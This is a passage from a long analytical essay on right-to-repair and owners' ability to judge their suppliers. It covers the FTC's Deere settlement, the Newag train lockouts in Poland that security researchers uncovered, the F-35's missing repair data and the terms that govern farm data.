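- restarting a machine after its software has restricted the engine because of an emissions fault.

Deere must offer these on "fair and reasonable terms", judged partly by whether owners and independent mechanics can afford them. It must also instruct dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

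Under a separate rule, Deere must offer owners a future tool once more than 50% of its US dealer locations have access to it, if the tool does essentially the same job as a current one or is reasonably necessary for repair. FTC chairman Ferguson (2026) explained the threshold in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, saying that a tool so many dealers have is past the pilot stage and likely to affect competition.

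The rule leaves a gap. If Deere had 1,400 dealer locations in the United States, it could supply 700 of them with a new tool and withhold it from every owner. It would not have to report this automatically either, because the duty to report a withheld tool begins at the same threshold. But Deere would have to leave half its dealers without the tool, so it probably couldn't do this for long with anything important.

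The order would last ten years from the day the court enters it. A court could extend it if Deere broke its terms, and the FTC or the states could bring a case over a violation for up to four years after it expired. A combine with an average lifespan, bought new on the day the order began, would outlast it by seven years.

The order has the force of law only once Judge Johnston signs it, as the FTC noted when it announced the settlement. The filed copy has a blank signature line, and the FTC's case page still listed the case as pending in late July. No signature appears to have been publicly reported by early December. Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime, but if the order is still unsigned, its ten-year term has not begun and a judge cannot hold the company in contempt for violating it. Deere's deadlines for notifying owners and reporting to the FTC also run from the court's entry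 of the order.

The rollout has gone ahead anyway. By August Deere had added temporary emissions overrides to PRO Service, according to Martin (2026), in *New John Deere Tools Give Farmers More Repair Control*, and in September Burnette (2026), in *John Deere Expands Digital Repair Tools for Farmers*, reported that more functions were on the way. The FTC order sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for several remaining items:

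- known solutions for repairs that do not involve reprogramming;
- notices of Deere's product improvement programmes;
- Deere's automated reports on machine health;
- fluid sampling;
- diagnosis and reprogramming without an internet connection.

Some functions have no fixed date. A few Deere models use engines from a manufacturer identified in the order only as "Company A". Deere must try to get this company's approval to release the tools for reprogramming those engines, and then has 90 days to release them.

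### Judging a fault and judging the design

These tools help even owners who don't do their own repairs. An owner who reads the codes and runs tests before the dealer arrives, then repeats them after the dealer leaves, has a good chance of noticing a failed repair. The earlier results can also help show that a repair was unnecessary.

In all of this, Deere sets the standard for good work. Beyond the listed items, the order covers any function a machine needs to work fully according to its factory specifications. An owner can therefore find out whether a combine works as Deere designed it, but may not be able to tell whether the design is good.

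Suppose, using invented figures, that the software cuts engine power when the coolant reaches 105°C. With PRO Service, the owner may be able to confirm that the temperature sensor is accurate. If the power drops at 105°C, the machine has no fault. The owner still doesn't know whether 110°C would have been safe, or whether Deere chose the lower limit to reduce warranty claims even though it would slow harvests.

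Farmers could not answer that question even with a dealer's access, because dealers cannot read the source code either. The code would show the limit but might not explain it, and most farmers would have to hire someone to read it. Deere's engineering tests would probably be more informative, but the order's definition of a repair tool excludes information that Deere does not distribute outside the company.

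Owners do get some evidence about design. The database of known solutions should show which problems are common, and notices of recalls and improvement programmes identify problems that Deere has decided to address. But the database need not include dealers' reports from before Deere publishes a solution. It may therefore omit common faults that Deere has not solved, which are the ones a buyer would most like to know about.

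An owner can also judge a design by its results, without access to the code. A farmer could compare fuel per acre, repair bills and days lost with those of a neighbour who owns another brand. Groups of farmers could do this better, since serious faults are too rare for a comparison of two machines to show much. Such comparisons become outdated if Deere changes the software after the sale. The order lets owners install updates, but nothing on its list expressly requires Deere to explain how an update changes the machine's behaviour. Such an explanation matters more for a driverless sprayer, because much of the quality of its work depends on software.

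### Lost access or lost skill

For the repairs that Deere reserved for dealers, the evidence mostly points to lost access rather than lost skill. According to the FTC, many independent mechanics used to work for Deere dealers. A technician who left a dealer to open a repair shop had the same skill as before but could no longer install a payload file.

The dealers' fears support the same explanation. They opposed giving customers even the limited tool because they expected to lose repair work, and one complained that it would encourage more technicians to leave and start their own businesses. The dealers would have had little reason to worry if nobody outside the dealerships had been able to use the tool.

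This is better evidence about independent mechanics than about farmers. The FTC described farms with their own repair facilities and owners who had learned to make repairs through training or experience, but it did not measure how well owners could diagnose electronic faults. Some may never have been able to, since learning on mechanical tractors did not necessarily teach them to interpret sensor readings. Only dealers had the full tool for about 26 years, so many younger farmers have never had a chance to practise with it.

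The case therefore gives little support to the strong claim that owners lose their judgement when they stop doing the work. It fits better with the weak claim that judging becomes more expensive, since an owner might have to pay a dealer just to learn what was wrong. But the extra expense came from Deere's restriction and not from a decision to delegate, since the owner still drove the tractor and often wanted to repair it.

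PRO Service gives owners the missing tools, so it comes close to an experiment that could show whether they lacked access or skill, but the results so far are hard to interpret. A WIRED article that Tsai quoted reported about a thousand daily users, while US farms have about 1.8 million Deere machines. Daily use may understate the number of users, because few people repair a tractor every day. If each user needed the tool on five days a year, a thousand daily users would mean about 73,000 users over the year. WIRED also reported that Deere struggled to make customers aware of the service. Price, a long habit of calling the dealer or a lack of skill could also keep the number of users down.

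A more informative study would have PRO Service users diagnose the same faults, and compare those who had kept repairing their machines with those who had relied on dealers for years. The reports Deere must file under the order cover licences, prices and complaints, but not whether owners' diagnoses were correct.

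## The Polish trains that stopped after independent servicing

Deere's customers knew that the company kept some repair tools for its dealers. But in 2022, some of a Polish railway's trains would not move after an overhaul, and neither the railway nor its workshop knew why. Security researchers later reported that the trains' software had stopped them under conditions that matched servicing by competitors of the manufacturer, Newag. Newag denies building any such function, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

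### Ready to run, but not moving

Lower Silesian Railways (Koleje Dolnośląskie), a regional operator, bought eleven Impuls electric trains from Newag in 2016. The trains need a major overhaul after a million kilometres. The warranty had expired by then, so in 2021 the railway invited bids. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won with an offer of about $5.5 million for all eleven. Newag asked for about $750,000 more, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), which summarises a talk by the researchers.

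SPS took the first train apart, sent the components to their makers for checks and put everything back together, following a manual of some 20,000 pages. The train then would not move. According to Redford, q3k and MrTick in *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, every system showed that the train was ready, and the brakes released when the driver pushed the lever forward, but the speed stayed at zero. The inverters, which feed the motors, were supplying no voltage, and the mechanics could find no fault.

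A second train did the same after its overhaul. SPS then used a third, working train to tow one of them away, but the third train also stopped once the mechanics had coupled the two. The researchers still had not explained why by December 2023. Another workshop, in Szczecin, had similar trouble with an Impuls train.

The railway cut its timetable because its six longest trains were out of service. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the manual contained no mention of one. SPS faced contractual penalties of more than $1,000 for each day a train stood idle. It suspected Newag but had no way to test this. Then someone at SPS searched the web for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a group known for its results in hacking contests.

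### Comparing working and stopped trains

Reverse engineering means figuring out how a product works by studying it, without the maker's designs. Michał Kowalczyk (Redford), Sergiusz Bazański (q3k) and Jakub Stępniewicz (MrTick) took the job. They had a stopped train, two spare control computers and a software kit from the computers' manufacturer. The kit could load a program onto a computer but could not copy one off it. One of the spares stopped responding when they loaded an older program. Eventually they found a debugging interface, a connection that engineers use to examine a computer's internal state, and copied the memory through it byte by byte.

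This gave them machine code without the programmers' names. They had to improve Ghidra, a free program for analysing such code, before they could read it properly. They also compared the memory of working trains with that of trains that should have run but didn't. Most of the differences were irrelevant, because almost every train had a different software version and different functions. But a few values were set in one train and zero in another.

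The group could test these values at a desk, because a control computer taken out of its train runs for a while before it detects that the rest of the train is missing. During that time, the group could see whether the computer would start the inverters.

About a month and a half into the work, SPS learned that the railway planned to end its contract within a week and turn to Newag. The group found a promising combination of values less than a day before the deadline. The railway's representatives were due at 9:30 on a morning in August 2022. The first train moved at 8:42 that morning, and SPS kept the contract.

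### The conditions for stopping

Over the following months the group analysed the software of 29 trains and found functions missing from the official instructions in all but five. The conditions varied from train to train:

- Location: the train would not run after spending at least ten days inside one of several areas marked by GPS coordinates.
- Time standing still: the train locked after 21 days without moving.
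- Parts: the train locked if someone replaced a certain component, which the software recognised by its serial number.
- Distance: one train had code to make it fail after a million kilometres.
- Date: one train displayed a compressor fault on certain days, although the compressor worked.

The marked areas covered workshops. One area, beside the main station in Bydgoszcz, fits the site of Newag's competitor PESA. The published coordinates for that area describe a strip about 40 metres wide and 550 metres long, which is hard to explain as a programming accident. Newag's own workshop was also marked, with an extra condition that the researchers thought was for testing.

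The date condition mistakenly compared the day, month and year separately, producing the fault if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The train had been due for servicing in November 2021, but it went in early and returned to service in January 2022, when the month was 1 and the condition was false. The fault therefore first appeared on 21 November 2022, when the train was not in a workshop. Without this mistake, the mechanics would have had less reason to suspect anything other than the compressor.

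A railway that judges a train by the train's own diagnostics depends on whoever wrote the diagnostic software. The railway had plenty of records, which are one of the five requirements for evaluation. But if the researchers are right, some of those records were false, and a mechanic who trusted them would have replaced a working compressor.

The group also found that a sequence of button presses in the cab could release a lock. After the media reported that SPS had got a train running, a software update removed this option. Reverse engineering shows only how the copied version of the software works, so an owner may have to repeat part of the work after each update.

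### Newag's denial and the dispute over licences

Newag denied in its 2025 white paper, *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?"), that it had ever introduced anything meant to cause breakdowns or keep competitors from servicing its trains. It argued that it had no motive, because maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It accused SPS of taking on the overhaul without the necessary software or licence, and of fitting unsuitable wheels and brake discs to trains in the past. It also said that the hackers had endangered passengers and that their interference could have caused faults.

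The argument about reputation holds only if customers blame Newag for the breakdowns. If they blame the workshop, Newag loses little and may win the next contract. The 5% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, since Newag bid more than $6 million for these eleven overhauls.

Even if Newag's complaints about SPS are true, they may not explain why the trains stopped. Newag's own chronology records that on 2 June 2022 the railway reported faults on two trains that had not yet gone for overhaul. The chronology does not describe the faults, but SPS's overhaul work could not have caused them.

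Newag has also suggested that the hackers added the locking code themselves. But in its copyright suit, according to Woźniak's *Newag admits*, the company stated that the hackers had installed no modified software. They had changed only stored settings, not the program, because a modified program would have needed certification before the train could legally run. They therefore did not repair the train with the date condition, which still locked every year in late November and late December.

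404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* reported that the researchers told their audience they were "100% certain" of their findings, and Woźniak wrote that Poland's computer emergency response team considered their conclusions trustworthy. This is good evidence of what the code does, but weaker evidence of who wrote it and why. Newag's development records might settle that, and a prosecutor is much better placed than a railway to get them.

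The legal argument is mostly about permission. In the Top System case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (translate it back into readable form) to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag replies that the railway never obtained the control software or a licence for it, so neither the railway nor anyone working for it was a lawful purchaser. It adds that changing one stored value corrected no error, so decompiling was unnecessary. Woźniak objects that nobody could have known which value to change without first understanding the program. This seems right in practice, but it has no bearing on the licence argument. If Newag wins on that, a railway could own a train outright and still have no right to find out why it stopped, unless it had negotiated that right when it bought the train.

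### The courts and the investigators

*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that by July 2024 Newag had sued SPS and Dragon Sector in the District Court of Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement. Newag demanded almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million) in the copyright case, and at the first hearing, in August 2024, the judge refused its request to exclude the public. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* counted two lawsuits. Neither appears to have produced a publicly reported judgment by early December 2026.

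SPS complained to the Polish competition authority in July 2022. According to Newag, the authority declined to open a case that year because it considered the matter a civil dispute arising from the railway's failure to secure access to the control system. The authority's own reasons do not appear to be public.

Prosecutors in Kraków opened a criminal investigation into whether someone had misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss. Bilewicz (2024), then acting National Prosecutor, confirmed in February 2024 that the investigation was under way but gave no findings. In March 2024, Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau (CBA) began auditing a contract for 17 Newag trains in West Pomerania (CBA, *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*). Newag had itself reported the interference with its trains to prosecutors and the security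 services.

In *We've not been trained for this*, Redford, q3k and MrTick counted six official investigations as of December 2024, two of them criminal. Two years later, no outcome of the criminal investigations appears to have been reported. Public buyers still order from the company. Railway News' *Newag Secures PLN 382.6M Order For 7 EMUs From Lesser Poland* (2026) reported that another region had ordered seven more Impuls trains for delivery in 2028 and 2029.

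### Blaming the wrong supplier

SPS's mechanics could dismantle and rebuild a train, and nothing suggests that they had lost skill through disuse. But reading machine code had never been part of their trade, so a copy of the computer's memory would not have helped them. The railway had neither the control software nor a licence for it. Explaining the stoppage required both the skill to read the code and access to it, so SPS hired people who had the skill and could get the access themselves.

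Until then, the evidence suggested that SPS was at fault. The trains had run before SPS overhauled them but not afterward, and SPS had been the low bidder. Such evidence can be very misleading. To use invented numbers, suppose the railway starts out 80% confident that its workshop is competent, and expects a competent workshop to return 2% of trains with an unexplained failure and a careless one 30%. If the first two trains both fail, the railway should be 98% sure that the workshop is careless.

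The result changes if the railway also allows a 5% chance that the trains contain a lock that stops them after any independent overhaul. After the same two failures, the probability of a lock rises to 74%, and the probability that the workshop is careless is only 40%. The railway reasoned soundly in both versions, but in the one without the lock it left out the right explanation.

A hidden lock can also make the manufacturer look better than it is. Redford and colleagues reported that railways had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which Newag could do in ten minutes. When Woźniak asked what the technicians did, Newag's spokesperson spoke of "restoring integrity" through diagnostics, verification and validation. A railway that didn't know about the lock would see the manufacturer fix a difficult fault that the independent workshop could not, and might reasonably pay more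 for the manufacturer's servicing next time.

The penalty clause made this worse. A railway needs such a clause to act on bad work, but this one made SPS pay for the delay whatever the cause. At $1,000 a day, the penalties on one train would equal that train's share of the $750,000 price difference after about 68 days. If a lock caused the delay, the railway was penalizing the supplier that had done its job, and it came within a day of giving the work to the other supplier.

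### What the investigation took

According to the record, three people took about two months to get the first train working, then spent "hundreds of hours" on further analysis. Nobody has published their fee. If the whole job took 300 to 1,000 hours at €100 to €200 an hour, it would have cost between €30,000 and €200,000, plus the spare computers. Newag would reportedly have charged at least €220,000 to unlock all eleven trains once, so the investigation was probably worth the money for a fleet of this size.

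An owner with one or two trains would probably have done better to pay for the unlocking, at least the first time, but would then never have learned what was wrong. Such an owner would also have more to fear from a lawsuit. Newag sued the workshop and the researchers, not the railway, but a workshop that expects a 10% chance of losing €1.4 million has reason to charge €140,000 more.

Small owners could share the expense, because most of it went into understanding the software. Once the group had written a tool to remove the locks, it could use it on other operators' trains. The group was lucky that the debugging interface was open. If the computers' manufacturer had closed it, the same three people might have needed far longer, or failed.

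The railway could have checked more cheaply whether the servicing was to blame by parking a train at SPS for three weeks without letting anyone touch it. If the train then would not move, the overhaul could not be the cause. If it still ran, the railway would have learned less, since the conditions differed between trains. The test needs no knowledge of software, but it needs a spare train, some suspicion of the manufacturer and, if the suspicion is correct, someone who can unlock the train afterwards.

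## The F-35 and the military's right to repair

The Polish railway had to hire outsiders to find out why its trains had stopped. The US Department of Defense employs thousands of engineers, mechanics and contract inspectors, so it should be far better placed to judge its suppliers. It is the main customer for the F-35, a fighter aircraft that Lockheed Martin builds. Contractors manage much of the repair work, the supply of parts and the training of mechanics. The department has more than 800 F-35s and expects to spend about $1.6 trillion supporting the fleet until 2088, according to *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

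The armed services cannot do many F-35 repairs themselves. They may still be able to judge Lockheed's work, because counting the aircraft that are ready to fly takes much less knowledge than fixing the others.

### Paying for results instead of data

When the F-35 programme began in the late 1990s, the US Defense Department adopted a strategy called Total System Performance Responsibility, under which contractors would run most of the support with less government oversight than usual. In a related arrangement, which the department calls performance-based logistics, the buyer sets a result, such as the share of aircraft that should be ready to fly, and the contractor decides how to achieve it. Contracting for results is the usual remedy for hidden action.

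The Department of Defense decided at the outset not to buy the F-35's technical data, meaning the drawings, instructions and other information needed to make or maintain its parts. Officials interviewed for GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) said the department had expected the data to cost more than it would save. They also said the approach was meant to cut programme costs and make contractors responsible for any support problems.

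Data rights are legal permissions to use and share such information. Under US defence procurement rules, the government generally gets broad rights to data from work it paid for, and narrower rights to data a company developed at its own expense. But these rights are of little use if the contract never required the company to hand over the documents.

The department probably gave up its best chance of a good price for the data. Until 2001, Boeing and Lockheed were competing for the F-35 contract, so the department could have asked both companies what the data would cost. After that, only one company could sell it much of the data.

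### Repairs the services could not do

Mechanics at all three bases GAO visited for the 2023 report said they could not make simple repairs like those they had long made on other fighters, because Lockheed or its suppliers held the instructions. During one deployment, a manufacturer's representative had to fly to a ship by helicopter to fix ejection seats. Requests for missing information could take 60 days to answer. Even ordering a part was difficult, because the part numbers were in a Lockheed database that mechanics could not open. Ten of the 14 bases that answered a survey question about this had to ask a contractor for part numbers about half the time or more.

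Training suffered too. At one base, mechanics said their initial course was mostly Lockheed's slides, with very little hands-on work. Manuals for the older F-15 and F-16 explain how each system works, which helps mechanics with faults that the repair instructions don't cover. F-35 mechanics at one base had so little of this information that they did not fully understand the aircraft or know how to troubleshoot common problems.

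More complex repairs take place at depots, which are large industrial workshops. The department had planned for its own depots to be able to do F-35 repairs by 2016. By April 2023 they could repair 44 of 68 main groups of components, and the department did not expect them to be able to repair all 68 until 2027. The number of parts waiting for repair rose from about 4,300 in 2019 to more than 10,000 in March 2023. Officials considered about 70% of these a normal part of the supply chain, which leaves around 3,000 that were not.

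The average repair took 141 days, against a goal of 60 to 90. Military depots averaged 72 days, less than half the manufacturers' time, though the manufacturers may have received the harder jobs. Missing data was only one cause of the delays; the services had also put off paying for depots, and the programme had underestimated how many spare parts it would need.

At least some mechanics who received missing instructions and equipment have been able to use them. Mechanics at one base now repair ejection-seat components that they couldn't repair before. The services maintain the software of other aircraft but lack the source code to maintain the F-35's. The evidence on repairs therefore points mainly to a lack of access, as it did with Deere's tractors.

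F-35 readiness has worsened since 2023. According to GAO, the share of time that the aircraft could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025, and the share of time they could perform all of them fell from 38% to 25%. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 decline to scarce parts, corrosion inspections and new aircraft that arrived unready because of software delays. By the mid-2030s, the services expect support to cost about $1.2 billion a year more than they have said they can afford.

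### Seeing poor results without being able to act

The department did know that readiness was poor. Its internal auditor examined a support contract signed in June 2024 for the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Oversight of Contractor Performance* (2025). The services had set minimum readiness rates, and the F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for all of them, received performance data from Lockheed every quarter. For operational aircraft at their home bases in fiscal year 2024, the figures were:

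| | Able to do at least one mission: required | Actual | Able to do all missions: required | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 70% | 59.0% | 65% | 52.6% |
| Navy | 75% | 70.1% | 60% | 38.1% |
| Marine Corps | 75% | 65.5% | 60% | 28.8% |

The department had a standard and records, two of the five requirements for evaluation, but it lacked a means to act on them. The programme office had left the readiness rates out of the contract, so inspectors could not formally demand that Lockheed correct a failure to meet them. By July 2025 the department had paid the company $1.7 billion under the contract.

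The contract also did not require Lockheed to meet the programme's deadline for urgent questions. The programme's instructions call for a first reply within 12 hours when a fault could cause death, serious injury or the loss of an aircraft, but officials described this as a goal.

The programme office argued that it could not fairly penalise Lockheed for delays outside the company's control. Its officials also told GAO that Lockheed had a lot of leverage in negotiations. For example, a waiver stops inspectors, until the end of 2026, from demanding corrections to Lockheed's system for tracking government property. A contracting official told the DoD Inspector General that Lockheed would not have signed the June 2024 contract without the waiver. A customer with hundreds of F-35s can't credibly threaten to switch suppliers, however well it understands the aircraft.

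### What the department could not judge

It was harder to tell how much of the poor readiness was Lockheed's fault. An aircraft may be out of action because Lockheed delivered a part late or because a military workshop was too busy to install one, and the overall readiness rate does not distinguish between the two causes.

From 2020 to 2023, Lockheed could earn fees based partly on the share of time that aircraft could perform all their missions. Each quarter, the programme office and the company adjusted this rate to allow for problems the services had caused. GAO found that the adjustments moved Lockheed into a higher fee band in 19 of 39 performance periods. The company earned more than $55 million in these fees. Without the adjustments, it would have earned an estimated $30 million.

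The reasons for the adjustments appeared valid under the contract, so the extra $25 million is not evidence of cheating. But the office had to work with Lockheed to determine Lockheed's share of the blame, and it paid more while readiness barely improved.

The current contract, which runs to 2028, instead bases fees on the supply of parts, which Lockheed controls more directly. This makes blame easier to assign, but no fee is tied to maintenance, even though Lockheed also leads much of the maintenance planning. Lockheed can earn a fee even when parts shortages leave aircraft unable to perform all their missions 38% of the time, while the programme's goal is 15%.

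On the bases, some inspectors lacked the information to check Lockheed's work. The DoD Inspector General surveyed 24 representatives who monitored the contract, and 12 reported problems accessing systems or data. One could not carry out 60% of their oversight duties without full access to the F-35's logistics system, which Lockheed controlled. Another lacked the technical manuals needed for repairs, and so could not check whether Lockheed had installed parts properly.

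But 23 of the 24 representatives said they did not monitor readiness requirements or the measures used to set Lockheed's fees, and the programme office had not required them to. Five of the 16 F-35 bases had no representative. More data would not have helped much where nobody was assigned to review it.

Cost was even harder to judge. GAO reported that the department lacked comprehensive cost information for individual spare parts and had no records showing how many it had bought or where they all were. Without this information, it is hard to tell whether a part was overpriced or the department already had one in a warehouse.

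The lack of cost data also made it harder to choose a better contract. Congress had barred the department from signing a performance-based support contract for the F-35 until the Secretary of Defense certified that it would raise readiness or lower costs. GAO found that in 2023 officials were unsure whether the contract would do either, and were asking Lockheed, the seller, for the data they needed to judge.

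Some failures were the department's own, and having Lockheed's drawings would not have prevented them. When GAO asked how the programme office had calculated Lockheed's fees for 2021 to 2023, the office produced three versions of its spreadsheet. It had also departed from the contract's formula without documenting the change, although this reduced the payments by an estimated $3.7 million.

This evidence counts against the strong claim that an owner who stops doing the work can no longer judge it. The department could tell that too few aircraft were ready, even though contractors had run most of the support from the beginning. The weak claim has more support, because the department needed information it had not secured to find out who was at fault or what a part should cost.

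The case provides little evidence about loss of skill through disuse, because the department never ran F-35 support itself and had no skill with this aircraft to lose. The programme office lacked experts in technical data, but officials told GAO that the individual services had them. Skill may become a bigger problem later, because the services plan to retire older aircraft that their own staff maintain, and some officials worried that this would shrink the government's repair workforce.

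### Attempts to regain control

A law for fiscal year 2022 requires the Air Force and Navy to take over managing F-35 support from the programme office by 1 October 2027. This moves responsibility from one part of the government to another and does not by itself take work from Lockheed. The department sent Congress a transition plan in January 2023, but GAO found that it described a goal without the steps to reach it. The change has been slow. As of June 2026, for example, the department expected to move F-35 parts into the services' own supply systems between December 2028 and December 2029.

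In April 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to include repair rights in new contracts and to seek them in existing ones. The order did not cover the F-35, which the Army does not fly. Later that year, the House and the Senate each put repair provisions in their versions of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, but negotiators removed them from the final version.

Supporters tried again in 2026. On 4 June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a fiscal 2027 defence bill with an amendment from Representative Pat Harrigan that would give the department access to critical technical data for repairs, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reported that the second-in-command of the Marine Corps wrote a letter in July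 about the effects of contractors' limits on repair data.

Congress had not passed the 2027 bill by early December. A new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was dated 8 December and awaiting introduction. The committee's June vote is weak evidence of what the final law will contain, given what happened to the provisions a year earlier.

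A repair law would help the department judge only some of the work. Manuals would let an inspector check whether a contractor had fitted a part correctly, but they would not put readiness rates into Lockheed's contract or give the department another supplier.

### The contractors' case

Jovovic (2026) notes in *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* that contractors fear losing revenue and control of their intellectual property. A company that designs a part with its own money may expect to recover some of that money through later repairs. If it must hand over the design to the government, it will probably charge more upfront or invest less. The fear extends to other contractors. GAO reported that some F-35 suppliers did not want to pass data through Lockheed because doing so could make them less competitive.

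The data may also go unused. A 2020 review for the department found that the programme office lacked the skilled staff to maintain technical data after receiving it. As an invented example, if the data for one component cost $40 million and saved a depot $5 million a year, it would pay for itself in eight years, but only if staff kept it current enough for the depot to use. This is a good reason to buy data selectively, but the department would have to know which data it needs.

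It is also unclear whether the government could run the whole system more cheaply. A 2021 study for the department compared four arrangements, from full contractor support to full government support, and recommended that Lockheed keep managing the supply of parts. The department later told Congress that the differences in cost were negligible. But the study had a limited scope, and its staff could say little about long-term affordability or setting up military depots.

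### The cost of rebuilding competence

No public estimate covers the full cost of rebuilding the government's ability to support the F-35. In 2014, GAO recommended that the department work out which technical data it had rights to, what else it needed and what that would cost. The department agreed, but GAO reported in June 2026 that the department still had not fully done so.

The F-35 programme office wants to spend $13.7 billion, on top of earlier plans, by fiscal year 2031 to improve readiness. This is the closest published figure for the cost of rebuilding competence, though most of the money is for other things. About $7.3 billion would buy spare parts and repair materials, and $3.3 billion would go to operations and maintenance. The remaining $3.1 billion is for procurement, including more repair capacity at military depots. The plan does not resolve the shortage of technical data.

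Time may be as much of an obstacle as money. Even if the depots can repair every main group of components by 2027, they will be 11 years late. In 2023, disputes over data were already pushing some of the work towards 2028.

Rebuilding the department's ability to judge contractors would probably cost much less than rebuilding its ability to replace them. Five full-time inspectors at each of the 16 bases would cost $16 million a year if each cost $200,000. That is about 1% of the $1.7 billion the department paid Lockheed in roughly the first year of the June 2024 contract. The inspectors would also need manuals, access to the logistics system and a contract with standards they could enforce. The department told the DoD Inspector General that it did not plan to add incentives until the 2029 contract, so for now even well-informed inspectors could do little about poor readiness except report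 it.

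## Farm data: who holds the records and what they can show

Farmers with modern machinery usually have better access to records than the inspectors who monitored the F-35 contract, some of whom could not open Lockheed's logistics system. Farmers can look up how fast the planter went, what the sprayer applied and how much the combine harvested. But the vendor often stores these records and sets the terms for using them. The records also leave out some of what a farmer most wants to know, such as whether a different amount of fertiliser would have earned more money.

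### One season's data

In spring the planter records where it went, how fast it moved and how many seeds it dropped. In early summer the sprayer records how much it applied at each point, and in autumn the combine measures the grain it harvests. On Deere's machines, a connection service called JDLink sends these readings to Operations Center, the company's online platform. In a data statement updated in April, John Deere (2026) reported 50 to 200 measurements per machine, some taken every second and others summarised over up to 30 minutes. A combine that took 100 measurements every second would produce 3.6 million numbers in a ten-hour day.

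Machine data describe the equipment and include engine temperature, fuel use, hours worked and the fault codes that matter for repairs. Agronomic data describe the field and the crop, and include seeds per acre, spray applied and yield. Deere classes much of the agronomic data as "operational data". It has separate rules for prescriptions, the files that set how much seed or fertiliser a machine applies in each part of a field. Deere promises to use prescriptions only to support the customer or to comply with the law.

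Both kinds of data can be raw (as the sensor produced them) or processed. A yield map is processed, because a combine cannot measure bushels per acre directly. A combine with a 30-foot header travelling at 4 miles an hour cuts about 0.004 acres a second. If 45 pounds of maize (corn) pass the sensor each second, the yield is roughly 11,000 pounds an acre, or 200 bushels at 56 pounds each. If the sensor reads 5% too high, the map will show 210 bushels an acre.

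That error would mislead a farmer who compared the field with a neighbour's. It matters much less when the farmer compares two strips that the same combine harvested on the same day, because it inflates both by the same percentage.

A 2018 John Deere privacy document describes how the platform "aggregated, enhanced and converted" incoming data before storing them for the customer. Some processing is necessary because nobody can read 3.6 million numbers. But an agronomist who wanted to recalculate the yield map would need the original readings and the sensor's calibration, because the map can't be recalculated from a picture of it.

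### Why ownership settles so little

Deere has taken more than one position on who owns farm data. In its answers for an industry certificate, published in Ag Data Transparent's *John Deere*, the company says that ownership is sometimes "complicated and unclear" and that control is the most important issue. In its newer Farmer Data Commitment, from John Deere's *Your Farm. Your Data. Your Call*, it tells farmers that the data belong to them.

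In Germany, nobody owns farm data in the way a farmer owns a tractor. The federal government explained this to members of parliament in July 2026 in *Datensouveränität landwirtschaftlicher Betriebe, digitale Agrarplattformen und der Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026). German civil law limits ownership to physical things, so rights of access and use determine who may do what with data. The distinction makes practical sense because a farmer still has a yield map after someone copies it, which isn't true of a stolen tractor.

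A farmer who wants to judge a machine or an adviser should therefore ask about other things:

- Access: can the farmer see the readings for each second, or only a total for the field?
- Format: do the records come as numbers that other software can read?
- Portability: can the farmer move past seasons to another company's platform?
- Permitted use: may the vendor use the farm's yields to decide what to charge it next year?

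A contract could name the farmer as owner and still give bad answers to all of these.

### Deere's terms and the industry's promises

The American Farm Bureau Federation, a national farmers' organisation, led talks in 2014 that produced a set of principles for companies handling farm data. The text in the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Privacy and Security Principles of Farm Data* (2014) lets farmers stop a service or halt data collection at any time, subject to continuing obligations. The part on keeping data, which Janzen Law's *Ag Industry Release Core Principles* (2014) reproduces, covers access and the return of original data. The EU instead passed a law, the European Union's *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since 12 September 2025. The three compare roughly as follows:

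| | Deere's terms (April 2026) | 2014 principles | EU Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Company terms | Voluntary | Law |
| Access | "Most data" in the account, and some machine data | Access while the company keeps the data | All readily available data, at the quality the vendor has |
| Format and transfer | File downloads, and links to other companies' software | Return of original data on request or after an agreed period | Free, structured and machine-readable; transfer to a third party on request |
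| Vendor's own use | Support, product development, warranty work, marketing and anonymised pooling | No unlawful or anti-competitive use, such as commodity speculation | Non-personal data only under a contract with the user |
| Keeping data | Deere may delete data after a service contract ends, subject to law | Policies should set out how long the company keeps data | Vendor must state the storage period before the contract |

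John Deere dealers can see a customer's data for support unless the customer restricts their access. According to Deere's notes on the Data Act, the company deletes a machine's data when the customer removes that machine from the account. A farmer who sold a combine and removed it from the account without first exporting the files could lose years of the machine's history, and with it the ability to compare the old combine with the new one.

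Reuters' *Farm groups, ag tech companies agree on data privacy standards* described the 2014 principles as non-binding when they came out. More than 37 companies quickly pledged to follow them, but many then failed to, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Updating the Core Principles for Ag Data*. An organisation called Ag Data Transparent later created a certificate based on the principles, and over 40 companies have earned it. Its members revised the principles in 2024 (Ag Data Transparent, 2024).

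To earn the certificate, a company answers questions about its agreements. One question is whether they address who owns the data after a transfer, and a company can answer by explaining its position, whatever it is. A common set of questions still makes contracts easier to compare. Janzen, a lawyer, told the US House agriculture committee that two similar products might come with very different contracts. But the certificate is evidence only about data handling, so a certified vendor's yield figures could be wrong and its advice poor.

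### What the Data Act gives a farmer

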